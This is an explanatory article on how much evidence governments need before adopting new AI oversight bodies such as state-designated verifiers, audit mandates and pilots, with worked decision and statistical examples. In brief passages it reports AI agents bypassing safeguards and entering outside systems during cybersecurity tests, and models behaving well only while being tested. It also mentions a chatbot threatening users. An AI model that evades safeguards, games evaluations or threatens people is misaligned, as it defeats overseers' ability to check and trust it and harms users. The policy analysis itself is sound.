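# Evidence Standards for Adopting New AI Oversight Institutions

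## New oversight bodies for AI and the evidence behind them

An AI oversight mechanism is a body, rule or procedure meant to check what the developers or users of AI systems do. Examples include a compulsory annual audit, a private verifier that works under a state licence, and a regulatory sandbox, where selected firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Evidence standards are the rules, written or unwritten, for how much a government should know about such a mechanism before adopting it, making it permanent or copying it from a neighbour. Medicines regulators have long held new drugs to strict evidence standards, but laws that create institutions rarely face anything comparable. In 2026, several American legislatures set up or proposed new bodies to check AI with very little experience to draw on.

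### From legal shield to voluntary scheme: California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and a companion bill on auditors on 9 September 2026, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates to assess the risks of AI systems. The oldest version of the bill on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page is about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Legislators later replaced the whole text with provisions on AI.

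Under the first draft of the AI proposal, California's Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each certifier would have written its own plan for auditing and certifying models, which the Attorney General could not modify. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a lawsuit even if the rest of the claim is proven. The next draft softened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person brought admissible evidence to the contrary.

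Under both drafts, people harmed by AI would have borne the risk of a bad certifier. They would have had to trust that a certificate meant a safer model, before any certifiers existed. In their proposed findings, the drafters nonetheless called this kind of cooperation between government and business "a proven approach" and stated that a certifier of the planned type "surpasses traditional regulation". The only research they mentioned there was on public opinion.

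Later versions dropped the presumption and moved the power to designate verifiers, first to a new state commission and finally to California's Government Operations Agency. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but those that do may pay it themselves at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

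The enacted law depends much less on trust than the 2025 drafts did. The public still has to trust the agency to recognise competence in a field with almost no track record, and trust verifiers to stay independent of the clients who pay them, but a mistake about either no longer puts an injured person at a disadvantage in court. However, the change also reduced the information available to the public. The 2025 drafts required verifiers to publish aggregated results of their assessments every year and to say whether developers had carried out the remedies they prescribed. The enacted law requires an annual report on methods, governance, funding and changes to the original application, which would not show how many models had failed.

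The final text also has no equivalent of a one-sentence clause on testing the scheme. The draft that California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed for a hearing on 1 July 2026 let the planned commission run "voluntary pilot programs to evaluate the effectiveness of standards", but did not require anyone to do so.

There is a reasonable argument for creating oversight bodies before testing them, since auditors cannot be tested until they exist. The committee listed seven California bills that had at some stage required independent audits, none of which had become law with that requirement. Business groups opposing one of the bills had described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent", short of both standards and resources. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by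 what standard. It also quoted Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), which wrote in 2024 that the way to find out what testing suits AI was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory third-party testing of models above a certain size because, he said, the risks had arrived. Events also pushed legislators in this direction. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, linked California's laws to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside computer systems.

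A prototype yields evidence only if somebody sets out to collect it, and on this the laws of 2026 differ a good deal.

### What other legislatures did

California's companion law regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Covered audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems an AI product needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not review their own work, and every report must disclose the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Auditors must also describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy or validity of their methods. This is the closest either California law comes to requiring evidence, but the act does not require anyone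 to test those claims or study whether registration improves audits.

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later. According to Cooley, another law firm, the audits apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company complies with the part of the law that governs these frameworks. The company writes the framework itself, under headings set by the statute, so a developer with a modest framework could in principle get a good report by following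 it. The company may also redact the report before the state receives it, and DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full version. Anyone who later wants to evaluate the audits would start from the redacted copies. Neither firm describes a clause on evaluating the scheme.

Only Connecticut wrote a pilot with an evaluation into law. The pilot is in one section of a broad act, which Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* dates to 27 May 2026. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 5* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection will approve at most five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for the pilot, which runs from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030. An applicant must name the risks it will check for, propose a definition of acceptable risk, and give measurable indicators with target levels.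 California's 2025 drafts at one point had nearly the same requirement. The commissioner may remove a verifier whose process is ineffective or misleading. A university institute designs the evaluation, which the department must complete by 31 December 2028.

Virginia considered a licensing scheme and then stepped back. In the original bill, published by the Virginia General Assembly (2026), the state's information technology agency would have licensed verifiers. A committee substitute of 4 February 2026, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), turned the bill into an order for a study. As enacted in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), it directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to consider six matters:

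- how large the risks from AI are in the state
- whether measurable indicators of risk exist
- what standards for reducing risk already apply
- how people currently judge whether those measures work
- what other states do
- what a scheme would cost

The Virginia General Assembly's budget amendment *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) set aside $25,000 for the commission's work. If the commission favours a scheme, it must also assess whether a state agency could run the licensing.

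The report was due on 1 November 2026. The Virginia General Assembly still listed it as pending in August, and no public copy had turned up by early December, so its conclusions are unknown. In October, Mirshahi (2026) reported in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* that the agency that was once meant to license verifiers had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks.

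U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" in June 2026. The California committee's summary describes a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that would license and could suspend IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it access to unredacted records, which is more access than Illinois gives its own officials. The center would publish periodic summaries of the audit findings.

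| Law or bill | What it requires | From when | Provision for evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Agency sets criteria for designating IVOs; developers may use them or not | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Report on working groups; no study of results | CalMatters |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register before conducting covered audits | 1 January 2029 | None | CalMatters |
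| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 | None listed | DLA Piper |
| Connecticut SB 5, section 33 | Pilot with at most five IVOs | 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030 | Evaluation due 31 December 2028; no comparison group required | Connecticut General Assembly |
| Virginia SB 384 | Study of whether to create an IVO scheme | Report due 1 November 2026 | The study precedes any scheme | Virginia General Assembly |
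| Great American AI Act | Licensed IVOs check large frontier developers twice a year | Discussion draft only | Periodic summaries of audit findings | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |

### Basic concepts of evaluation

Judging schemes like these takes a few terms from evaluation research, all of which have ordinary counterparts.

A pilot is a first, limited use of a mechanism, with or without anything to compare it to. For example, a café might serve a new soup only on Tuesdays before putting it on the menu. The staff will soon know whether the kitchen can cope, but it will be harder to tell whether the soup brought in the Tuesday customers, since some of them would have come anyway.

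Testing whether an oversight mechanism works requires a comparison group of similar cases without the mechanism, to show what would have happened anyway. A gardener testing a fertiliser, for example, feeds only half the tomato plants, because if all of them were fed, the effect of a warm summer could be mistaken for the effect of the fertiliser. Comparison groups for the new AI laws will be hard to find. Illinois will audit every large frontier developer, so none will be left unaudited, and comparing with other states helps little because the same companies sell the same models there.

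A randomised trial assigns the mechanism by chance. If a school tests a new spelling book and lets parents choose, the keenest families may all pick the new one, and their children would have done well with either. Drawing names from a hat spreads those families across both books, but the method needs many names. Few companies pass Illinois's thresholds for revenue and computing, so a draw could easily put all the most careful developers in one group.

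Selection bias is error that arises when the cases tried or reported differ from the rest. Voluntary verification is prone to it. California and Connecticut both let developers choose whether to take part, and those most confident of passing have the most reason to do so. If verified models later cause less harm than unverified ones, the difference may be due entirely to which developers volunteered.

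A finding is more reliable if it has been replicated on new cases, preferably by other people. States that build similar schemes could replicate one another's findings if they measure the same things. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, complained that California, Ohio and Connecticut were developing distinct frameworks on different assumptions. That variety raises companies' compliance costs. Evaluators could learn a lot from it, but only if the states first agreed on common measures, which none of these laws requires.

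External validity is how far a result holds in other places, at other times and at larger scale. Change over time is a particular concern with AI. Connecticut's evaluators will study verification of the models available in 2027 and 2028, but legislators will use the findings to decide on a scheme for later models.

### Four questions inside "does it work?"

People who ask whether an oversight mechanism works may mean any of four things, and they often offer evidence about one as if it settled another.

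They may mean whether it was carried out. For an audit law, this covers whether competent auditors existed, whether companies hired them, and whether the auditors saw what they needed and filed their reports. This is the easiest question to document, and new bodies can fail at this stage before any other problem arises. The October finding on Virginia's technology agency bears on this question.

A second meaning is whether behaviour changed, which is to say whether a developer did something it would not otherwise have done. Illinois will produce some usable evidence here. Auditors must describe material deviations from the law and recommend improvements, so a patient reader could check whether a company acted in 2029 on what its auditor recommended in 2028. Even then the company might have made the change unprompted. (What researchers know so far about how AI audits perform is a subject for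 a later section.)

Most people care about whether harm fell, but that is much harder to establish. The Illinois act aims at catastrophic risks, which are rare, so ten years without a catastrophe would be just as consistent with useless audits as with excellent ones. Connecticut's pilot also covers personal injury, property damage and privacy harms, which may be common enough to count.

Another question is whether the mechanism was worth the cost. California's Government Operations Agency expected an earlier version of the auditor registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is at least 200 times what Virginia set aside for its study. Companies also face fees, demands on staff time and delays. An assessment should count false reassurance too, because a weak audit that leads customers or courts to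 relax their scrutiny could leave people worse off than no audit.

Connecticut's evaluation criteria cover these questions unevenly. They include how the pilot was implemented and how far industry took part. They also include whether the pilot met its targets for preventing harm, although the verifiers themselves propose the risk definitions and targets. They cover the effect on innovation and economic growth, but not what the scheme costs the state. No criterion deals directly with whether developers changed their conduct. All the criteria are optional, since the act provides only that the institute's methods "may take into account" these points. The evaluation is due only eighteen months after the pilot begins, and in that time the department has to receive applications, approve verifiers and sign an agreement with each, and the verifiers have to find developers willing to take part. By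 the end of 2028 Connecticut should know whether its scheme ran, but it will probably know very little about whether the scheme prevented any harm. The legislature will then have seventeen months from the institute's report to decide what to do before the pilot expires.

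## How much evidence to require before acting

Whether Connecticut should accept an evaluation that reveals little about harm depends on what it would take to get better evidence and what would happen while the state waited for it. Since 2024, researchers and politicians have debated how much evidence AI rules need, using the term "evidence-based AI policy". Most of that debate has been about evidence that AI is dangerous, but a legislature setting up an oversight body also needs evidence that the body will work.

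### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on AI safety, and wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Seventeen academics took a milder position in an article that year, accepting that governments should act but wanting risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before anyone adopted "highly committal policy".

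The best argument for a high standard is that bad rules last. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In July 2025 twenty scholars, including many from the group of seventeen, proposed a way out in the journal *Science*. As their lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explained in a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), governments should use policy to produce evidence faster, so that a shortage of it does not paralyse them. They could press frontier developers to disclose how they reduce risks, encourage outside testing before release, and legally protect researchers who test models in good faith.

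Bommasani conceded that people have used the demand for evidence to block regulation. A standard is easy to abuse if nobody has said what would meet it, because its defenders can always ask for one more study. The newsletter Transformer made this point in November 2024 and argued that anyone sincere about evidence-based regulation should name the findings that would make them act. If-then commitments do this by tying a specific response to a specific result, such as stricter security once a model can help a novice make a weapon.

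Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, went further and argued that the existing evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, although researchers could have learned a lot from one. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a harm that has never happened leaves no data at all. The Challenger space shuttle had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen authors of the 2024 article had ties to AI companies or other businesses that the article did not disclose. (The *Science* article of 2025 does list its authors' commercial ties.)

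Critics of high evidence standards mainly cite tobacco and fossil fuels as historical examples. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Companies in both industries knew more than they admitted. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that tobacco firms' own research had confirmed the dangers of smoking, and that ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

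Casper and colleagues concluded that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt the right kind of regulation. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but makes process rules more urgent. They list fifteen evidence-seeking policies, which are mainly meant to produce information about risks or about what works. These include model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They consider voluntary documentation inadequate because lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down the dangers of their products. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed fully required independent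 risk assessments, and only China, the EU and South Korea did so in part.

They anticipated two objections. To the complaint that the policies would be burdensome, they answered that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do much of what the policies require. To the fear that disclosure would lead to heavier rules later, they answered that it would do so only if the information persuaded people. Their choice of history is a more serious problem. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous because the warnings turned out to be right, so these two cases cannot show how often a high standard of evidence has spared the public a useless rule. Their estimate of the downsides is also more convincing for some of the fifteen policies than for others. They call the downside of registering a model "practically negligible", since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but an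 independent assessment that wrongly clears a dangerous model does more damage.

The California report, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, argues for acting before anyone has observed harm. It notes that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, and cites the Stern Review, a British study that put the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions at about 1% of world output a year and the cost of failing to do so at 5% or more. The report also warns that the chance to act early can pass. The internet's designers built its early protocols for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, and the underlying weaknesses remained even after that.

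A sceptic can reply that predictions are only as good as the theory behind them. Physicists understood carbon dioxide well by the 1980s, but Bommasani and colleagues themselves described AI evaluation in 2025 as nascent, and some experts expected societal-scale harm within months while others did not expect it for decades. The internet example can also support caution, because it shows that early design choices are hard to undo, and this would apply equally to a badly designed oversight body.

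All three groups recommend similar measures, including disclosure and outside testing. They differ mainly over how much proof a government needs before it restricts what developers may build or release.

### Evidence of a risk and evidence for a remedy

Since then, evidence that AI is risky has accumulated quickly, but it has not produced agreement about what to do. In September 2026, *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop biological weapons. According to *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* (White), Amodei urged companies to slow the development of frontier models, with support from OpenAI and xAI, while David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, was dismissive. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*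 (Nix, 2026) found that lawmakers under growing pressure to act agreed on very little. That September, Brookings published a collection of essays by its scholars titled *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026).

A government can have excellent evidence of a risk and still choose a poor remedy, as the United States did with tobacco. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers, and in 1964 the Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on the packet stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules then pre-empted tougher efforts by the states. The medical evidence did not show whether a warning on the packet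 would make people smoke less.

Nobody doubted that car crashes kill, so the uncertainty about seat belts was about the remedy from the start. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the American government required belts in new cars from 1968, after almost a decade of fact-finding and opposition from carmakers. Belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year, by an official estimate.

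Bengio and colleagues report growing real-world evidence for several AI risks but only limited evidence that efforts to manage them work, partly because too few developers report incidents. This weakens both the case for acting now and the case for waiting. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing technology. But even a perfect measurement of marginal risk would not show whether a state should license verifiers or hire its own inspectors.

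Casper and colleagues treat independent assessment as a way to get evidence, so governments need not wait for evidence before adopting it. That holds only if the assessments are accurate. Auditors who cannot detect problems, or would rather not, produce reports that add nothing to public knowledge. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco compare the danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. AI models can also learn to behave well during tests, and may do so without any engineer intending it.

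So an evidence-seeking policy needs some support of its own, though how much depends on the stakes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that assessors of AI systems justify the evidence they require based on the claim, how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what else is feasible. This is a sensible starting point, and it also applies to the bodies that check those systems. A small calculation makes these considerations easier to compare.

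### Adopt, try first, or adopt reversibly

Health services face this choice whenever a promising treatment arrives with uncertain benefits. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* sets out four possible decisions: approve the treatment, reject it, allow it only within research, or approve it while research continues. The same options are open to a legislature considering an oversight mechanism. Five quantities matter, and the values here are invented for illustration:

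- the chance that the mechanism works, *p* = 0.5
- the benefit if it works, *B* = 100
- the harm if it does not work, *H* = 60
- the cost of a trial, *c* = 5
- the share of the benefit lost by waiting for the trial, *d*

The amounts could be in millions of dollars or any other unit, as long as they all use the same one. Benefit and harm are both relative to leaving things as they are, which counts as zero. The harm would include wasted money and any accidents caused by false reassurance.

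Adopting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20. That is better than doing nothing, so a government with only those two choices should adopt.

Suppose instead that the government tries the mechanism first, and that the trial shows for certain whether it works. The government then adopts the mechanism only if it works, and never suffers the harm. It pays 5 for the trial and loses the share *d* of the benefit while it waits, so trying first is worth 50(1 − *d*) − 5. With no loss from waiting, this comes to 45, more than twice the value of adopting now. Trying first is better than adopting now only if waiting loses less than half of the benefit.

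The trial spares the government an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*, here 30, in exchange for *c* and an expected loss of *pBd*. So in general, trying first is better than adopting now when *d* is smaller than ((1 − *p*)*H* − *c*) / (*pB*).

The size of *d* depends mostly on how long the mechanism would stay useful. If an audit rule would bring equal benefits each year for ten years, an eighteen-month trial loses 15% of them. If AI changes so fast that the rule will be obsolete in three years, the same trial loses half, and the government might as well adopt the rule at once. Rapid change in AI is therefore an argument against long trials, although it also makes a mistaken rule obsolete sooner.

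The calculation also implies that no study of this mechanism, however good, is worth more than 30, because research has value only when it might change the decision. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* gives the example of a health programme expected to avert a net 368 disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death). Further research could have shown that the programme was not worth running, but this was unlikely, and the expected gain from the research was only 59 disability-adjusted life years averted. On that basis, a funder should have paid no more than $17,800 for the study.

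The government could also adopt the mechanism reversibly and measure its effects while it runs. It would collect the benefit from the first day and withdraw the mechanism if it turns out not to work. It would still suffer a share *r* of the harm, because injuries happen before the withdrawal and some costs are unrecoverable. If measuring costs the same 5 as the trial, and the measurements are as good, this option is worth 50 − 30*r* − 5, or 45 − 30*r*. It beats adopting now whenever *r* is below five sixths, and it beats trying first whenever *r* is less than about 1.7 times *d*.

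With three tenths of the harm unavoidable (*r* = 0.3), the three options compare as follows:

| Share of benefit lost by waiting (*d*) | Adopt now | Try first | Adopt reversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 36 |

Adopting reversibly is the best option except where waiting loses little of the benefit. This result rests on the generous assumption that the government will find out if the mechanism fails and will then withdraw it, so it doesn't support a general recommendation to adopt first and study later. Let *q* be the chance that both happen. The value of adopting reversibly, still with *r* at 0.3, falls to 15 + 21*q*. If *q* is 50%, that is 25.5, less than a trial is worth when waiting loses three tenths of the benefit. If *q* is below about 24%, the government would do better to adopt the mechanism without measuring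 its effects.

There are good reasons to expect a low *q* for AI oversight. A rule that applies to every company at once leaves no comparison group, as in Illinois. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial for health economists, notes that approving a treatment can reduce the chances of collecting more data, which is a reason to limit the treatment to research. Gasser and colleagues add that measures become less reliable as companies and models adapt to them, and recommend regular independent checks on whether they still measure what they should. A legislature that learns of a failure may also do nothing about it. Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, try to address this, and a later section examines how well they work.

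Real trials are imperfect too, and small pilots are especially unreliable, as the next section explains. But a trial does not have to settle everything. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* examined a type of keyhole repair for complex aortic aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the body's main artery). No randomised trial had tested the repair. Few patients needed it, so resolving all the uncertainty would have been worth only about £11 million to Britain, too little to justify a long and expensive trial. Most of the uncertainty concerned deaths from the operation itself, which a short trial or a well-designed observational study could measure. For AI verifiers, a similar short study might test only whether they notice serious problems in a model, since little else about the scheme matters if they do not.

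### What moves the threshold

Changing some of the figures above matters much more than changing others. The table below keeps the chance of success at 0.5 and the cost of the trial at 5. The last column gives the largest loss from waiting at which a trial still beats both adopting now and doing nothing.

| Situation | Benefit if it works | Harm if it does not | Value of adopting now | Try first if *d* is below |
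|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Failure does little damage | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.10 |
| Failure does great damage | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.90 |
| AI risk is ten times greater, failure does the same damage | 1,000 | 60 | 470 | 0.05 |
| AI risk is ten times greater, and so is the damage from failure | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 0.59 |
| Mechanism replaces protections worth 40 | 60 | 100 | −20 | 0.83 |

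More severe potential harm can lower or raise the amount of evidence needed before acting, depending on what happens if the oversight mechanism fails. If failure would only waste some money, the threshold falls, because the benefit of a working mechanism would be far larger than the loss. People who worry about catastrophe often argue that the stakes leave no time for trials, and in this case they are right. But if the damage from failure grows with the stakes, as it would if a government let developers release more dangerous models because a verifier had approved them, the threshold ends up slightly higher than it started. Advocates of urgent action therefore need to show that their mechanism would do little damage if it failed. An incident-reporting rule probably meets that condition, but a licence that permits release may not.

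Reversibility affects the choice through *r*. Agencies hire staff, verifiers build businesses that depend on the scheme, and developers reorganise their testing around it. These costs cannot be recovered if the law ends, and the people who bore them may fight to keep it. The health literature treats such costs as a reason to study first even when a technology looks worthwhile. *Unifying Research and Reimbursement Decisions* (2015) adds that a poor expected value rules out approval but is not enough by itself to justify rejection. In the last row of the table, for example, adopting the mechanism at once would be worse than doing nothing, yet a trial with no loss from waiting would be worth 25.

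That row also shows why the quality of existing protections matters. A mechanism added to weak protections can help a lot and displaces little, but one that replaces working protections has to outperform them to do any good. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 fell into the second group because they would have weakened the existing right to sue. Dropping the legal shield made a failed verifier less harmful, so legislators needed less evidence to go ahead. Connecticut lowered its evidence requirement in a similar way, by keeping its pilot small and temporary, although its weak planned evaluation keeps *q* low.

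Whether to run a trial first also depends on how likely the mechanism is to work. In the original example, adoption is better than doing nothing if the chance of success is above 37.5%. If the chance were 80%, a trial would be worthwhile only if waiting lost less than about 9% of the benefit. Few AI oversight mechanisms have a record that would justify an estimate of 80%.

### The evidence for existing rules

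Opponents of a new oversight body often point out that there is no evidence that it works, but much the same is true of the arrangements it would join or replace. Bengio and colleagues judge it too early to assess in detail how the EU's AI Act, South Korea's framework act or California's 2025 transparency law, SB 53, will affect risks. Most leading developers have published voluntary safety frameworks, but outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them, and one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. It is also unclear whether liability law can be applied effectively to harms that are hard to trace to a particular design decision.

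Doing nothing leaves these arrangements in place, and sometimes leaves the courts to improvise. After the Morris worm, prosecutors used a two-year-old computer crime law to convict its author, but the conviction did nothing to repair the network. Requiring proof only from new institutions therefore protects whatever rules came first. Older rules in other fields did not start with proof either. Bommasani and colleagues write that American building codes balance safety and economic output well, and that it took "significant trial and error" to get there.

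Existing rules deserve some credit because people know how they work and someone has already paid to set them up. Courts also have a long record with other dangerous products, which is at least indirect evidence of how they might handle AI. A fair comparison looks at the likely results of both the old arrangement and the new one, with the same allowance for ignorance about each.

Where that comparison stays unclear, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under every possibility that remains credible. For AI auditing, a duty to keep unredacted reports for later evaluators would be justified whether or not audits work, because the reports would help explain how they work or why they fail. A rule that lets only audited models onto the market would be justified only if the audits are good.

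## What a handful of successful pilots can show

The comparison between trying a mechanism first and adopting it at once assumed that a trial shows for certain whether the mechanism works. Real pilots are much less informative, especially when there are only a few. Suppose Connecticut approves five verifiers, the most its law allows, and all five perform well. Other states would hear of a scheme with a perfect record, and some would want to copy it.

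### Five successes out of five

If five out of five pilots of this kind of verifier succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of *s*, the chance of five successes in a row is *s* to the power 5. When *s* is 55%, that is about 5%, the usual cut-off for treating a result as too unlikely to be luck. For *n* successes and no failures, the lower limit on the true rate is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*.

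| Successes, with no failures | Lowest true success rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A legislature might accept less than 95% confidence, but even at 80%, five successes in five pilots would rule out only success rates below about 72%.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they depend on the pilots being independent and typical. Connecticut's verifiers would answer to one department and examine the same generation of models, for developers that volunteered. Anything that makes the work unusually easy in 2027 will probably do so for all five, so their results may be little more informative than those of one or two independent pilots.

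Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 places each pilot a mechanism that does nothing, and each pilot has a 30% chance of looking successful anyway. That figure is plausible for a pilot with vague aims and no comparison group, since incidents might fall because newer models are better. On average six of the 20 will look successful, and the chance that at least five will is 76%. If only those six are published, readers see six successes and no failures.

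Now suppose there were only five pilots and all had to report. If the mechanism did nothing, the chance that all five would look good is 0.3 to the power 5, or about 0.2%. The same five reports would then be strong evidence that the mechanism does something. A reader who doesn't know how many pilots started cannot tell these situations apart. A public list of pilots, with each entry made before the results come in, would solve this with very little effort. None of the 2026 state laws described earlier requires one.

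### How likely a positive result is to be true

A proper trial with a comparison group has a much lower false-positive rate than 30%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance that a trial of a useless mechanism will give a positive result. But that does not mean a positive result has a 95% chance of being right. The medical researcher John Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, set out how to calculate the chance. It also depends on how many of the ideas under test are any good, and on statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real:

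chance that a positive result is true = (power × share that work) / (power × share that work + false-positive rate × share that do not)

Suppose one in five oversight mechanisms is effective, and governments test 100 of them in small trials with a power of 0.3. Of the 20 that work, six give a positive result. Of the 80 that do not work, four give a positive result by chance. A mechanism with a positive result therefore has a 60% chance of being effective.

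If an independent team then repeats all ten positive trials with a power of 0.8, on average 4.8 of the six real effects and 0.2 of the four false ones will show up again. A result that passes both trials therefore has a 96% chance of being true. The next table shows how much that chance depends on the starting assumption, and what a failed repeat would mean.

| Share of mechanisms that work | After one positive trial (power 0.3) | After a positive repeat (power 0.8) | After a repeat that finds nothing |
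|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 83% | 6% |
| 20% | 60% | 96% | 24% |
| 50% | 86% | 99% | 56% |

Nobody knows what share of AI oversight mechanisms work, so the first column is guesswork. But a state can raise the statistical power of its pilots. If the repeat pilot also had a power of only 0.3, failing to find the effect would lower the chance that the mechanism works from 60% to about 53%, so the state would learn almost nothing.

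These figures assume honest analysis and full reporting. Ioannidis added a term for bias, the proportion of would-be negative trials that researchers report as positive, perhaps by switching to a more flattering outcome. If that proportion is one in ten, the 60% falls to 39%. The chance also falls when many teams test the same idea and people hear only that somebody found an effect. If ten states each ran the small trial above, and people heard only that at least one had succeeded, the chance that the mechanism worked would be 38%.

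Replication can undo this damage if people also count the failures. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to cases where several studies succeed. Suppose ten studies, each with a power of only 0.2, test the same idea in a field where one idea in eleven is right. By their formula, the idea has an 18% chance of being right if at least one study is positive, and a 74% chance if at least three are. They warned that this gain depends on adequate power and complete reporting. They also distinguished a true repeat, which retests exactly the same finding, from a loosely similar study that researchers count as support. Without common measures, the various state verification schemes would be only loosely similar studies.

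Many statisticians would not go as far as Ioannidis's title. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply under the same main title, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose. But they found the argument partly circular, because the model assumes that no study can provide more than modest evidence. The formula gives a result that barely passed the 5% threshold the same weight as one that passed it easily. It also sorts ideas into true and false, although real effects come in every size. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this simplification. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* takes the middle position that a single study is rarely if ever definitive, but that this doesn't discredit science as a whole. For a legislature, the useful part of the calculation is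 the comparison between one trial and two, which holds up under a wide range of assumptions.

### Why small studies exaggerate

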